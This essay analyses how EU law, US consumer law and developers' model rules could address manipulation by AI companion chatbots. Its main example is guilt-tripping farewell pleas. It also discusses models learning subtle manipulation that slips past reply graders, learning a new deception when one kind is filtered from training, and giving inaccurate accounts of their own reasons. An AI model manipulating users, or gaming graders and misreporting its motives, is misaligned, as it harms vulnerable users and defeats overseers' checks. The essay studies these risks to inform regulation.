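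The new bans deal with intent differently. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks them if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A business that uses someone else's system breaks them only if it uses the system for the purpose of generating such material.

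Legislators could write a similar rule about manipulation. A companion app would break it if its pleas were foreseeable and reproducible and the company had no adequate safeguards. An auditor with output-only access could test in an afternoon whether the pleas are reproducible, and recurring pleas would be decent evidence that any safeguards don't work. But this kind of rule suits images better than conversations. Most people can see whether a picture shows a naked person, even if they can't tell whether that person consented. A rule about manipulation would still have to define the outcome that companies must prevent.

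National authorities enforce Article 5. Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it has completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. The Commission has separate powers over developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the EU's AI rules is about incidents at AI labs, so that test seems unlikely to clarify what "purposefully" means.

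### The average consumer

EU consumer law has used an effect-based criterion since 2005. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices that can lead consumers to make decisions about a product that they would not otherwise have made. According to the European Commission, authorities don't have to prove that anybody's behaviour changed, only that the practice is likely to affect the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

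Under the average-consumer test, judges and officials use their own judgment to decide what a typical reaction would be. They don't have to find that a certain percentage of people were misled, though the Commission advises them to consider behavioural research. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, which makes the standard more realistic. But officials still have to predict people's reactions. In DeepMind's experiment, tripling a model's manipulative cues barely affected how many people changed their minds on policy, and an official who read only the transcripts might easily have predicted a bigger difference.

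The Commission adopts this test for the AI Act and usually applies it to the average member of the group that a system targets. This works badly when a system severely harms only a few people. For example, the average user is unaffected by a plea that keeps two users in 100 up every night and has no effect on the rest. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider particular individuals instead, such as when a system tailors its manipulation to each person.

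A second ban in the AI Act, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission doesn't think these vulnerabilities include loneliness, since anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a), but then an authority has to prove that the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.

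*Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends redefining the "average consumer" standard to reflect that everyone can be vulnerable online. A policy brief by the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes that exploiting digital vulnerability should count as a failure of professional diligence, which would put more weight on how a company behaves than on how a typical customer reacts.

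American law on deception has a similar structure. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. If a practice targets a particular group, such as people who are terminally ill, the agency considers how it would affect a reasonable member of that group. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, but intent can serve as evidence of effect. If the agency finds that a seller meant to imply a claim, it infers that the claim mattered to buyers.

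This law covers only part of the guilt message, because "I exist solely for you" is a claim that could mislead someone, while "Please don't leave" is a request. For practices that don't mislead anyone, the agency can use a separate ban on unfair practices. It must then show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company would presumably reply that users can avoid the injury by closing the app.

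### Banning designs by name

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the Act's preamble, this can happen "either on purpose or in effect". But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. An app where each user talks privately to a chatbot is probably not an online platform in this sense, because platforms spread their users' content to the public.

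On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close these gaps. Article 10 would ban traders' online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. This criterion is based on likely effects, though applying it still requires deciding what counts as manipulation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

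Another part of the proposal could matter more for companion apps. Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", which sounds like it covers purchases but not a user's choice to stay for another twenty minutes. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal would make explicit that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. They also welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. A recent bereavement might then count as a source of vulnerability if it was serious enough to impair someone's judgment.

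Article 10 also refers to a *blacklist* of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. According to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), a draft leaked two days earlier named ten, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions false claims that a product is almost sold out.

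With a blacklist, an authority only has to prove that the trader used a listed design, not that the trader intended or caused any effect. Legislators have already considered how such designs usually affect people, so nobody has to measure the effect in each case. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school can't get off by showing that no child was nearby. If a blacklist included "telling users who say goodbye that the chatbot will suffer", an auditor could prove a breach with a few screenshots.

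Checking some blacklist items would require more than a screenshot. To show that "only two left" is false, an auditor needs to know how many are in the warehouse. An item's wording can also reintroduce an intent test. The EU's existing blacklist, from 2005, bans false claims that an offer is available only for a very limited time, but only if the trader makes them "in order to elicit an immediate decision". Few traders would have another reason, so the phrase may rarely cause trouble, but the ban could have been written without it.

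The 2005 list also shows how literal blacklists can be. It bans traders from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. The ban on this guilt trip applies even if the customer doesn't feel guilty or the trader's job really is at risk. A chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you" works on its user in much the same way, but the list doesn't cover it because the chatbot isn't talking about a job or asking the user to buy anything.

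A longer blacklist would help, but language models can rephrase a message endlessly. Suppose a companion app's software tests a thousand farewells and discards any that match the blacklist. It will then keep the most effective of the rest. That could be something like "By the way I took a selfie today", which arouses curiosity instead of guilt. This can happen even if nobody at the company is trying to evade the law.

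The proposal partly guards against this. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could add to the list of deceptive designs without a new law, whereas only the legislature could change the 2005 list. Sibony and colleagues would extend this power to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The proposal also bans conduct that undermines compliance with its rules on digital fairness. The general ban in Article 10 would still apply to unlisted designs, but an authority relying on it would again have to argue about likely effects.

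Blacklists can also ban harmless messages. Some users ask their AI companion to play a jealous lover, and a rule against pleading would ban the scene they requested. An exception for such requests would allow these scenes, but companies might then bury a "request" in the sign-up form. People who write a blacklist must decide, before seeing the cases, whether to ban some harmless messages or leave a loophole.

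### Predicting emotional dependence

The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, includes a rule for AI companions. Providers of companions accessible to minors would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would also apply to general conversational chatbots. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) describes this as a shift from regulating what AI systems tell children to regulating how companies design the interaction.

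The rule is effect-based and doesn't mention intent. It doesn't require harm in the usual sense either, since providers must avoid dependence itself. It suits companion apps better than the AI Act does, because an authority wouldn't have to trace a child's sleepless nights to a particular deceptive technique.

Dependence is hard to detect because it develops slowly and looks a lot like affection. Roeingh imagines a companion app that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. None of these messages seems harmful, but months of them might lead the child to rely on the app instead of on friends. An auditor who read any one conversation would find nothing to report. Providers would have to assess the risk before release, when no child has yet used the product for months, and most would have to monitor it afterwards.

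Even with months of data, someone would need to decide how much attachment is too much. A teenager who talks to a chatbot every evening may be dependent on it, or may be getting through a bad year with its help. Roeingh suggests that the doubtful cases begin where the chatbot acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. An auditor can find all three of these manipulative cues in transcripts and use them as evidence of a likely effect, which is reasonable if research shows that children exposed to them become more dependent.

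Another part of the same article would stop these chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it, such as when a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before. This rule is much easier to check, because an auditor could tell the chatbot about a pet rabbit on Monday and ask about it on Tuesday. But like a blacklist, it tests a chatbot's design rather than its effects, so it will sometimes ban the use of memory that would have helped a particular child.

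### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers' rules usually cover much milder influence than the AI Act does. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how its Claude models should behave, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise "bypass someone's rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is mainly a process-based criterion, close to Noggle's idea that manipulation leads people into faulty mental states. The constitution also bars businesses that build products on Claude from having it manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or threats.

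The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, state that the assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and list psychological manipulation and selective emphasis among the ways it might do so. This criterion is based on the model's own intent. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages behaviour likely to contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which is closer to an effect-based criterion.

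Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds at which the company must consider stronger precautions. In September 2025, the company added one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if the model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The threshold concerns capability, so a model could reach it without ever having manipulated a real user.

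| Rule | Main criterion | What it implies for the guilt message |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no exploiting weaknesses or bypassing rational agency | Process | Rules it out if the guilt is unfitting |
| Anthropic: businesses can't have Claude manipulate users against their interests | Process and effect | Rules out an order to send it, if staying is bad for the user |
| OpenAI: no steering towards the model's own agenda | Intent | Rules it out if the model itself wants the user to stay |
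| OpenAI: no encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | Effect | Probably rules it out, whoever's idea it was |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for harmful manipulation | Effect, as a capability | The message falls far below it |

If the operator ordered the guilt message, OpenAI's rule about the model's own agenda wouldn't apply, because the agenda is the operator's, but its rule about emotional reliance still could. An intent-based rule alone therefore doesn't cover manipulation on someone else's behalf, and both companies use other criteria to cover at least some of it.

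A rule for the model can refer to the model's reasons because, unlike an auditor's test, it is meant to guide the model's choices. Suppose a father tells his son not to compliment his grandmother just to get money from her. The boy can follow this rule even though his grandmother could never prove that he had broken it, because he presumably knows why he wants to compliment her. The rule also covers tricks that his father hasn't thought of, which a list of forbidden compliments would not.

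For a language model, the comparison holds only if the rule affects how the model chooses its words. Developers try to achieve this through training, for example by having another model grade replies against the rule. But a grader that sees only replies has roughly the same evidence as an outside auditor. Suppose it catches 90% of obvious guilt trips and 10% of subtle ones. If something else in training rewards long sessions, the model may learn to use subtle ones. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered one kind of deception out of their training data, the model learned another way to win approval.

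An intent-based rule can guide a model well and still be hard to enforce, even for the model's developer. Developers can get more evidence of a model's intent than outsiders can, because they can give the grader the model's written reasoning or test how the model behaves when they change what it believes. They can also explain the reasons for a rule during training, hoping the model will apply it to situations that no grader has covered.

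### Would the influencer be comfortable revealing it?

Anthropic's constitution includes a rule of thumb for recognising manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. For example, a companion chatbot might beg a user to stay because longer chats earn the company more money. If it wouldn't be comfortable telling the user that reason, it probably shouldn't make the plea. By contrast, a chatbot that reminds a user of a midnight application deadline could comfortably disclose that it did so because the user had asked for a reminder.

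This test has a clear advantage over defining manipulation as hidden influence, because it requires only that people could disclose their influence, not that they always do. Disclosing every influence would make conversation unbearable. A doctor who speaks gently to a frightened patient doesn't announce it, but she wouldn't mind if the patient noticed.

However, this test misses open pressure, such as that from a teenager who nags for a phone and readily admits that he will keep nagging until he gets one. It also raises false alarms. Someone taking a friend to a surprise birthday party would not want to reveal the reason until they arrive. The constitution's "probably" allows for such cases, and the friend will be glad to learn the truth. We could therefore ask whether the person would object on finding out, which would permit the surprise party and also count against the plea.

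Asking how the other person would react also helps with shameless influencers. Werner's self-centred Egon can always pass a test that depends only on the influencer's comfort, because he thinks other people's minds are at their best when they serve him. Language models raise a related problem, because training affects what they would be "comfortable" disclosing. A company could train a chatbot to say cheerfully that it pleads with everyone. The chatbot would be more honest, but its pleas might still work on people who find it hard to say no.

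The most serious difficulty is that the influencer has to know its own reasons, and people are often wrong about theirs. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, in tests with planted hints, language models often failed to mention the hint that had changed their answer.

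A chatbot might therefore apply the disclosure test in good faith and still approve a manipulative message. If training that rewarded long sessions has given it a habit of pleading, it may be unable to report that cause. Asked why it pleaded, it might reply that it was being friendly, and be comfortable disclosing that. The test is most useful for influence that a model plans in its written reasoning, where the reason is at least available to it, and least useful for habits, even though a habit can affect far more conversations.

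When an outside auditor asks the chatbot for its reasons, the answer is just another output, which might be accurate, mistaken, or part of the character the chatbot is playing. The auditor can sometimes check the answer by replaying the conversation without the stated reason to see whether the chatbot's response changes.
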